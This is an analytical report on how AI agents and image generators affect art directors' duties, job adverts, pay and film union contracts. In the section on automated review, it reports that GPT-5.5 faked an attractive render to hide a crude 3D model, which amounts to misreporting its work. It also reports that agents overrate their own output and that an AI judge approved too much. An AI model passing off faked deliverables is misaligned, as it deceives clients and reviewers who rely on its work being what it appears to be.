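The third score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The only competitor scored in Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed about half as many projects (20.8 percent).

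Some of the early rise came from better testing conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*), while later ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. But the models also improved. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, which was released shortly before it.

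None of these sources gives a success rate for design projects, and it can't be inferred from the overall rate. If 40 of the 240 projects were graphic design, for example, the 99 successes could include all of them or none. The individual examples are more informative. Even in October 2025, successes were concentrated in creative work, including making ads and logos. Evaluators accepted a pair of Halloween-themed Facebook ads that Manus made from a client's recipe photographs and a discount code.

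Animation was harder. One brief was for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, using a recorded voiceover. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's version was smoother and better matched to the sound, but still not good enough to deliver. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring also fell short of a professional standard, because the prongs holding the stone looked crude. These results don't show what Fable 5.2 can do.

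A client doesn't need a high success rate to benefit from trying an agent first. Let *p* be the freelancer's price, *c* the cost of an attempt by AI and *q* the chance that it succeeds. A client who hires the freelancer only if the AI fails pays *c* + (1 − *q*)*p* on average. This is less than *p* if

*c* < *qp*.

When *q* was 2.5 percent, an attempt at a $200 project was worth making only if it cost less than $5, including the client's time spent checking the result. Attempts cost $2.34 on average before counting that time, and checking took the evaluators 11 minutes. When *q* is 41.3 percent, the threshold rises to about $83. The Center for AI Safety allowed most models up to $50 per project and Fable 5 up to $150, so the AI's cost could still matter for a cheap logo. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work.

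The index excludes most of what art directors do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or client contact, and whole categories such as project management and brand strategy. They also told the agents not to ask questions. In the Halloween example, the client had already chosen the theme, photographs and wording. An agent that completed all 240 projects would have shown that it can do production work well, but not that it can find out what a client wants.

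Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. They expect workers to spend less time making things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers now do. That is likely for designers who keep their clients. But the briefs in the index came from clients, and a client can send a brief to an AI agent instead of a designer. The client would then do the delegating and checking.

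### Software that directs and approves

Developers are also automating parts of direction. *VibeGame* (2026) describes a system that makes a complete game from a short request. One AI agent expands the request into a full design document, and another generates concept art to set the game's visual direction. After the user confirms both, other agents build the game. Finally, an agent plays it and uses a vision model to check whether it looks as intended.

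In a studio, an art director would do much of this work by setting the look, briefing the artists and comparing the results with the original idea. A *VibeGame* user only approves the look at the start. But the paper describes a research system and is not evidence that studios have handed this work to software. Users may also discover what they dislike only after the game exists, and have to keep directing it.

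Automated review already helps agents improve their own work. The Center for AI Safety added a critic agent to its tests because agents tend to overrate what they have made. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back for revision, much as an art director does in rounds of corrections.

Final approval is harder to automate. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched theirs on older models. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 percent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was better at comparing models than at deciding whether their work was good enough.

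In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A reviewer who didn't open the 3D file might approve the work based on the picture. An art director who approves a poster on a screen faces a similar risk if nobody checks the print file.

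The judge's mistakes are weaker evidence about the newest models, which may be better at both making and reviewing work. The mistakes also suggest that an agency can use software for first comments long before it can safely let software make the final decision.

### The art director's nine duties

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists nine typical duties of an art director. In the table, "automated in part" means that software can now do part of the duty, even if few studios use it that way. "Unchanged" means only that there is no direct evidence of change.

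| Duty | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how best to represent a concept visually | Sped up | Professionals in Adobe's survey rate AI highly for brainstorming |
| Decide which photographs, art or other elements to use | Expanded | Interviews by Adobe, with no figures on hours |
| Develop the overall look | Automated in part | *VibeGame* generates a game's look for the user to confirm |
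| Manage designers and other design staff | Unchanged | None, though employers now have fewer designers per art director |
| Review and approve other people's work | Automated in part | AI critics improve drafts, but the Center for AI Safety's judge accepted too much |
| Talk to clients to develop an approach | Expanded | Interviews by Adobe, with no figures on hours |
| Coordinate with other creative departments | Unchanged | None |
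| Develop budgets and timelines | Unchanged | None on who prepares them, though some deadlines are shorter |
| Present designs to clients for approval | Sped up | Art directors can mock up ideas with AI, but there is no evidence on the meetings themselves |

The duties don't take equal time, so counting the rows would be misleading. An art director who spends half the week with clients and an hour on budgets would notice a small change in client work much more than the complete automation of budgets. The mix of duties also varies by industry. On a film, much of the job is hiring and supervising people who design sets, so faster brainstorming affects less of the job than it would in advertising.

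The two "expanded" marks are the least certain. Adobe says that selection, direction and client communication have grown as software speeds up the work before and after them. Its survey asked about the use of AI for each task, feelings about it and how capable it seemed, but not about hours. An activity can also take up a larger share of the week without taking longer. If an art director spends 10 hours on mock-ups and 10 on choosing and client meetings, and AI cuts the mock-ups to 5 hours, the share spent on choosing and meetings rises from 50 to 67 percent even though they still take 10 hours.

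Records of AI use are not enough to show what designers and art directors now do. The ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled show that people request pictures more often than layouts, but these records contain only what people type. An art director who rejects 39 pictures and keeps one may type nothing while choosing, so the records could miss the selection work that is supposed to be growing. Time diaries from the same art directors in successive years would be far better evidence.

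### Are all designers becoming directors?

Choosing among options is one part of an art director's job, along with setting the visual approach, supervising people and answering to clients. Designers therefore do not all become art directors if software makes the pictures and they choose among them.

Suppose a designer used to draw three versions of a packaging design and now generates forty, picks the best five and shows them to her art director. She makes more choices than before, but her role hasn't changed, because the art director still sets the approach, makes the final decision and presents the result. She would be closer to a direction role if she could send her choice to the client without asking anyone.

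Designers also made choices before image generators existed. The O*NET OnLine task list includes deciding the size and arrangement of pictures and the style of type, and preparing instructions for the workers who assemble the final layouts. But designers rarely managed people. "Guiding, Directing, and Motivating Subordinates" comes 25th among the 26 work activities that O*NET lists for them. Image generators give designers more pictures to judge without giving them staff to supervise.

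Directing people also requires different skills from directing an image generator. A junior designer may misunderstand the brief, ask a useful question or take offence at criticism, and should need less guidance the next year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists leadership, which includes motivating other artists, as an important quality in an art director. An image generator needs no motivation to produce more versions, but the person who approves an image is still accountable if the campaign offends the client's customers.

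Ju and Aral found that when two people worked together, those who devoted more of their messages to friendly or emotional matters made more ads. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such messages went with about 0.4 more ads per person. With an AI partner, the same increase went with almost no change in the number of ads and with lower quality. These are correlations, and pairs who were already working well might have chatted more. Still, they suggest that someone who is good at directing software won't necessarily be good at leading a team.

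Some designers are losing direction work, like the freelancer in Hasan's interviews whose clients send her AI-generated ideas as briefs. Desktop publishing had a similar effect when it gave designers the typesetters' production work. Software can therefore move designers towards direction or away from it, depending on whether they or their clients use it to set the approach.

There may also be too little direction work for everyone. The hypothetical studio needed 2,000 hours of production and 500 of direction for its 100 projects. If software did all the production, only the 500 hours would remain. To keep all its staff busy, the studio would need five times as many projects, or 25 hours of direction on each project instead of 5. Some extra time is likely, because someone has to look through the additional versions, check the files and establish who owns the images. But clients would have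 to pay for those hours, and the agents that make the pictures are starting to do some of the checking.

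## Judging whether the art director title persists

The number of American art directors grew by about a third between 2018 and 2024, from 101,000 to 135,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth does not prove that the title is safe, because most of the additional art directors were self-employed, and nobody knows how many of them direct other people. A title can also stay in use after losing its authority and pay, so judging whether it persists requires several separate tests.

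### Four tests

| Test | Evidence that the title persists | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Employers and freelancers still use the title | The title disappears from adverts and credits, even if the duties continue under another name |
| Visual approach | Art directors decide what the work should look like | Clients, other managers or software set the look, and art directors carry it out |
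| Supervision | Art directors guide other people and approve their work | Art directors make finished work alone, and someone else approves it |
| Pay | Art directors earn more because they carry responsibility | Their pay falls to that of designers with similar experience |

The tests only make sense if jobs are compared with what the title meant in the same industry before 2022. Junior art directors in London agencies never managed staff, so an advert for a junior role with no staff to manage is no sign of decline there, though the same advert from an American magazine would be.

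Official job counts are weak evidence of whether people still hold the title of art director, because statisticians classify employees by duties, not title. Job adverts and screen credits are better evidence, and both still use "art director" widely.

No national figures show who sets the visual approach. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the same nine duties for art directors, word for word, in its 2019 and 2025 descriptions. Image generators arrived between the two, so the wording probably matches because nobody rewrote the list, not because the work stayed the same.

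A strict standard for supervision comes from a template job description by SHRM, an association for personnel managers, in which the art director hires and trains graphic designers, organises their schedules, evaluates their performance and handles discipline and dismissal. A looser standard would count anyone who reviews and approves other people's designs. American employers have fewer designers per art director than they used to, so the average art director probably has fewer people to supervise by either standard.

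Salaried art directors pass the pay test for now. Their median pay was 84 percent higher than graphic designers' in 2018 and 82 percent higher in 2025. But art directors also have more experience, and employers might pay extra for that alone. A better test would compare art directors who have staff with equally experienced art directors who don't. If both groups earned the same, the extra pay would not be for supervising.

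### How the count can grow without more supervisors

The share of art directors who work for themselves rose from 59 percent in 2018 to 62 percent in 2024. The increase is small, but it implies that most of the growth was in self-employment.

| Art directors in the US | 2018 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 59,600 | 83,700 | +24,100 |
| Others | 41,400 | 51,300 | +9,900 |
| All | 101,000 | 135,000 | +34,000 |

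Self-employed art directors account for about 71 percent of the increase (67 to 74 percent, given rounding in the published shares). Some of the growth may also come from the wider official definition of the occupation.

The number of people who call themselves art directors could rise while supervisory jobs disappear. Suppose a city has ten art directors, all employed and leading teams. Two lose their jobs and go freelance but keep the title. Five designers are laid off at the same time and start calling themselves art directors to attract better commissions. The city now has 15 art directors, but only eight lead teams.

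The national figures don't show that this has happened. The number of art directors in ordinary jobs rose about 24 percent over the six years, so supervisory jobs may well have grown too. Freelancers can also supervise people. The Bureau says that self-employed art directors still have to work with designers or other staff, and some hire illustrators and photographers for each project. To find out how many freelance art directors supervise others, a survey would have to ask them whom they briefed in the past year and whether they could reject that person's work.

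### Advertising

Forrester's *CMOs' "AI Creative Leap"* describes how art directors joined copywriters at agencies as mass media grew, and how the pair had become the modern creative team by the 1960s. The pairing was still standard at the agency Droga5 (2024), which advertised for an art director who would work with a copywriter to produce many ideas quickly and be willing to learn from everyone around them. This junior job passes the holder test and part of the visual approach test, but it never involved supervising others.

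The clearest sign that the pairing of art director and copywriter was ending would be agencies advertising for one person to do both jobs. Some of this may be starting. Ovative Group, a media and marketing firm, wants its art director to work with copywriters but also to understand AI writing tools deeply. If one person with a chatbot can produce acceptable copy, an agency might keep the art director and drop the copywriter, or the reverse. The title would then survive only where the agency kept the art director, whose job would be broader than before.

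The supervision test depends more on who reports to an art director than on who works with one. In September 2026, the advertising group WPP had a vacancy online for a specialist who generates images and video clips with AI. The specialist works with art directors and copywriters but reports to a "Creative Director (AI)". An art director there may still decide what a campaign looks like without managing the person who makes the pictures.

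Recruitment Room's *GenAI Senior Art Director* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the art director still leads a team, but "Gen AI Creators", who operate image generators, have replaced the designers. These two vacancies show that both arrangements exist, but not which is more common.

### Seven adverts from 2026

Seven job adverts online between March and July 2026 show what employers now want from art directors. They are Ovative Group's in Chicago, The Pekoe Group's *Art Director, Ads* in New York, Crayons Network's in Delhi, Brandtech+'s *Senior Art Director*, Design Project's *Sr. Graphic Designer*, one on the job site Mediabistro, and *Art Director / Creative Director* from the image-generator company Leonardo.Ai.

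The seven adverts are examples rather than a representative sample. A search about AI is most likely to find adverts that mention AI, and none of the seven comes from a publisher, film company or games studio.

| Advert | Some of the duties and skills required |
|---|---|
| Ovative Group | At least 3 years' experience; develops ideas with strategists and copywriters; portfolio must show AI-enabled work |
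| The Pekoe Group | Turns each week's briefs into several campaigns at once, sometimes going from idea to finished asset in a day |
| Crayons Network | 5 to 7 years' experience; combines concepts with careful execution; working knowledge of tools such as Midjourney and Firefly |
| Brandtech+ | Delivers finished assets on time across several projects; keeps up regular training in AI tools |
| Mediabistro | At least 5 years' experience; expert in Adobe software; already uses generative AI in daily design work |
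| Design Project | At least 6 years' experience; explains the creative reasoning to clients in pitches |
| *Art Director / Creative Director* | Conceives, directs and makes images, video and sound with AI tools |

At least five of the seven employers want AI skills or training. A sixth advert, on Design Project, also mentions AI tools, but the site says it expanded that part itself, so the employer may care less about them than the advert suggests.

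Most of these art directors would spend some of their time on production. The Pekoe Group is the clearest example, since an art director who finishes assets the day she thinks of them probably makes many of them herself. This isn't necessarily new, because art directors did production work long before image generators. Establishing a change would require comparing adverts from the same employers in 2021 and 2026.

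The table doesn't include staff numbers. A job advert can omit staff who report to the post, so this sample can't show how many people the art directors would supervise.

The job site Ladders lists Ovative Group's advertised post at $75,000 to $93,000, which is 19 to 48 percent above the national median for graphic designers but 19 to 35 percent below the median for art directors. The employer asks for only three years' experience, while new art directors in the United States typically have at least five. This could be title inflation, where a job gets a grander title without growing to match it, but it could equally be an ordinary post for someone early in an art direction career.

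The Design Project listing is headed "Sr. Graphic Designer", but the description is for a senior art director. A researcher who counts only headings would record it as a production role, even though the duties are those of a direction role.

### Film

Film contracts and credits define the art director title much more tightly than advertising does, but not consistently. *Filmcraft*, a book on production design, explains that the art director used to head the art department and now works for the production designer.

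Masaro (2018), in *The Title of Production Designer*, traces the production designer title to *Gone with the Wind*. The film's producer, David O. Selznick, gave William Cameron Menzies the first such credit because designing a film had become much more complicated. The production designer is now responsible for a film's overall look, and the art director is their deputy.

People therefore still work as film art directors and supervise others, but art directors lost the final say on the visual approach decades before image generators. IATSE 856, a Canadian film union branch, says in *Art Department* (2023) that they carry out visual elements "as delegated by the Production Designer". They may still contribute to the look, since EBSCO reports that art directors on large films meet with the prop master and the costume and set designers to develop it.

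This history is a warning to other industries that a title can survive because a new one is created above it, whose holders take over the most important decisions. If agencies let an "AI creative director" choose the visual approach, art directors could remain numerous and well paid but no longer make that choice.

In New York, however, the contract still uses the older meaning, in which the art director is the head of the department. United Scenic Artists' *Motion Picture Production Agreement* (2024) covers films and television that major producers make in and around the city. It defines the art director, "alternatively entitled" production designer, as the person who is responsible for set designs, illustrations and models and who approves the sets and properties.

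The agreement turns each of the four tests into a rule:

- **Holders.** Every New York-based production must engage at least one art director, from before shooting starts until it ends. The union has agreed not to refuse waivers unreasonably.
- **Visual approach.** The art director approves sets, properties and the dressing of sets.
- **Supervision.** The head scenic artist, whom a production must engage during construction and shooting, answers to the art director. Assistant art directors are optional.
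- **Pay.** The minimum for a cinema film has been $6,001.25 for a five-day week since October 2026. An assistant's minimum is $846.60 for an eight-hour day, or $4,233 for five days.

The art director's minimum is about 42 percent higher than the assistant's, though the comparison is rough because a film art director's week may include days longer than eight hours.

Credit rules normally require a production that credits its director of photography to give the art director a credit of equal size next to it. The art director and producer can agree on whether that credit reads "Art Director" or "Production Designer", so a drop in "Art Director" screen credits could reflect a change in wording rather than a loss of art directors.

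The agreement also lets a producer require art directors to use AI, and anyone who writes prompts or oversees an AI system stays under the contract while doing so. A producer may not make employees supply prompts in a way that displaces another covered worker. But if the union takes a dispute to arbitration, the arbitrator can't ban the software.

An art director who works mostly with software would therefore keep the title, credit and minimum pay until at least September 2027, when the agreement ends. The title's survival in New York film is weak evidence about what art directors do there, because producers must hire one whether or not the work has shrunk. The number of assistants, illustrators and set designers under each art director would be better evidence, since the contract doesn't fix it.

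The Art Directors Guild, a separate union, closely controls the higher title of production designer. According to *Production Design Credit Waivers* (Kamogawa, 2025), one of its committees approves first-time requests for a production design credit and any credit that two people share. The Directors Guild's agreement with employers also restricts the use of the word "Director" in other unions' credits (DGA, 2020). Unlike a freelance designer, a person working on a unionised film can't become an art director just by changing an online profile.

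The Guild's latest public dispute over AI was about storyboards, the drawings that plan a film shot by shot. In June 2026 the director Martin Scorsese promoted FLUX, an image generator, and suggested using it for storyboarding. The Guild, whose members draw storyboards, accused him of betraying artists, according to CNN Chile's *El Sindicato de Directores de Arte acusa a Scorsese de "traicionar"* (2026). If directors generate their own storyboards, storyboard artists lose work first. Art directors could then lose some of the staff they supervise and some influence over how a film looks, while keeping every right in their contracts.

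### Publishing and games

Art directors in publishing now often oversee websites as well as covers and page layouts, but their share of the occupation must have fallen since 2018. Publishers employed 3 percent of American art directors that year and were among the four largest groups of employers. By 2024 they had dropped off that list. The number of art directors they employ may not have fallen, because the whole occupation grew.

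In 2019, the Bureau was already projecting that publishers would employ 10 percent fewer art directors by 2028, as print declined relative to other media. A drop in art director jobs at publishers is therefore evidence of an AI effect only if it is faster than projected.

Many of the people a magazine's art director directs are freelancers. She might commission an illustrator for the cover, ask for changes and approve the final version. If she generates the cover herself with AI, she still sets the visual approach and answers to the editor, but she no longer directs an illustrator. A count of credited illustrators per issue would show this change, but the magazine's payroll wouldn't, because the illustrator was never on it.

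According to the careers publisher Vault, art directors in games and other digital media help create the look of a game or control the style of websites, menus and other screens. The supervision test gives different results for large and small studios, as it did before AI, because the art director on a small game may have few artists to direct. If generators let more small teams finish games, the number of art directors could rise while the average number of artists under each one falls, even if large studios don't change how they work.

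These are job profiles, so they describe a typical post rather than the recent work of particular people. They are good evidence of what the title means in each industry, but a change in its meaning would be slow to appear in them.

### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to four people whose jobs are difficult to classify.

| Case | Holds the title? | Sets the visual approach? | Supervises or approves? | Has the pay? |
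|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art director who directs only software | Yes | Yes, if she chooses the look | Approves images, but supervises nobody | Depends on the employer |
| Designer promoted in name only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Freelancer who adopts the title | Yes | Depends on the client | Only if she hires or briefs others | Unknown, because no survey covers it |
| "AI creative lead" with an art director's duties | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the employer pays the same |

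**The art director with no staff.** Employers are already advertising jobs like this. A 2025 advert on the University of the Arts London jobs board sought someone to create fashion images with AI who could both "creatively lead and execute" the work. Whether such a job is still art direction depends on who makes the final creative decisions. If the person hired chooses the look, presents it to the client and answers for the result, they do most of an art director's job, without the management. If a creative director chooses the look, the person hired is in a production role, regardless of their job title, because they are writing prompts until the images match someone else's choice.

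An employer could still pay an art director less if she lost the management part of her job, on the grounds that she was responsible for fewer people.

A new title costs an employer nothing, so it can substitute for a raise. Suppose an agency has two art directors and ten designers, and gives four of the designers the art director title without any new authority. Everyone does the same work as before, but the agency now has six art directors and six designers. The number of designers per art director has fallen from five to one, which looks like a dramatic shift from production to direction.

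Title inflation should have little effect on official counts, because employers are meant to report duties. But whoever fills in the form may go by titles, so some inflation could still get into the figures. Researchers could detect it by asking the same person, before and after a promotion, whose work she approves, who approves hers, and what she earns. The promotion changed only her title if all three answers stay the same.

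A freelance designer can call herself an art director on her website. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since she may have directed campaigns for years in a staff job. Her contracts are better evidence of the work she does now. If a client pays her for a visual approach and lets her choose the photographer, she is directing, but if the client sends a finished concept and wants twelve banners by Friday, she is doing production work. She may do both in one week, but the statistics can record her main job under only one occupation.

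An art director whose title changed to "AI creative lead" would fail the holder test even if nothing else had changed. The statistics should still classify that person as an art director because the duties match, but a count of job adverts by title would show a lost art director job.

The size of that error depends on how a researcher treats titles that combine old and new words, such as Jellyfish's *Gen AI Art Director* (2026), which advertises a post at a marketing agency in Sydney. Suppose employers place 100 adverts for art directors one year. The next year they place 80 for "art director", 15 for "Gen AI art director" and 15 for "AI creative lead", all with the same duties. Counting only the exact title gives a fall of 20 percent. Including "Gen AI art director" reduces the fall to 5 percent, and counting by duties gives a rise of 10 percent.

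Some of the new titles may not last. Crayons Network and Ovative Group already require AI skills from people they simply call art directors, so "Gen AI art director" could fade as "desktop publisher" did, leaving the old title in place.

Other job titles combine two ranks instead of naming a tool. In 2026, the American branding agency Monigle advertised for a *Creative Director, Art Direction*, a title that makes art direction a specialism within a more senior role. If such titles spread, art direction could continue with fewer people called art directors.

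IPA's *The new job titles AI is generating for adland* argues that AI is creating new and improved roles in agencies while making basic creative work cheap. It cites the World Economic Forum's estimate that 170 million roles will be created and 92 million displaced by 2030, as if AI caused all of these changes. The estimate also includes the effects of other trends, such as the green transition and demographic change, and covers all sectors worldwide. It therefore doesn't show how many new roles will be in agencies, or how many will replace an art director's job instead of adding to it.

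### Function or label?

The best argument that the art director title persists because the function does is that companies commissioning a campaign want someone to understand their problem, choose one approach out of many and take the blame if the result is wrong. Cheaper pictures don't remove that need, and more options may increase it. Employers act as if they agree. They still pay salaried art directors far more than designers and want people who can explain their choices to clients, and at least one has put an art director in charge of the people who operate the generators. Employers trying to save money would have little reason to keep paying so much extra for a title that was only a label.

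That argument is stronger for art directors on a payroll than for the self-employed majority, whose pay and authority nobody measures. The figures for the extra pay also date from May 2025 at the latest, before some of the software that now checks and revises designs.

The argument that "art director" is only a label is that the title survives under conditions that have little to do with direction. Freelancers can give it to themselves, London agencies give it to beginners, and New York film producers have to hire someone in the role. Most of the film industry kept the title after art directors lost their main power. It would probably remain common even if software and clients made most of the visual decisions, so its survival is very weak evidence that art directors still make them.

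But the title has always been used loosely, so loose use today doesn't show that the job has lost substance. The label argument needs evidence of change since 2021, such as art directors supervising fewer people, having less say over the final version or earning a smaller pay advantage. The number of designers per art director has fallen, which fits the argument, but the pay advantage has held steady, which counts against it. Agencies could supply much of the missing evidence by checking their own files to compare who approved the final artwork on similar campaigns in 2021 and 2026.
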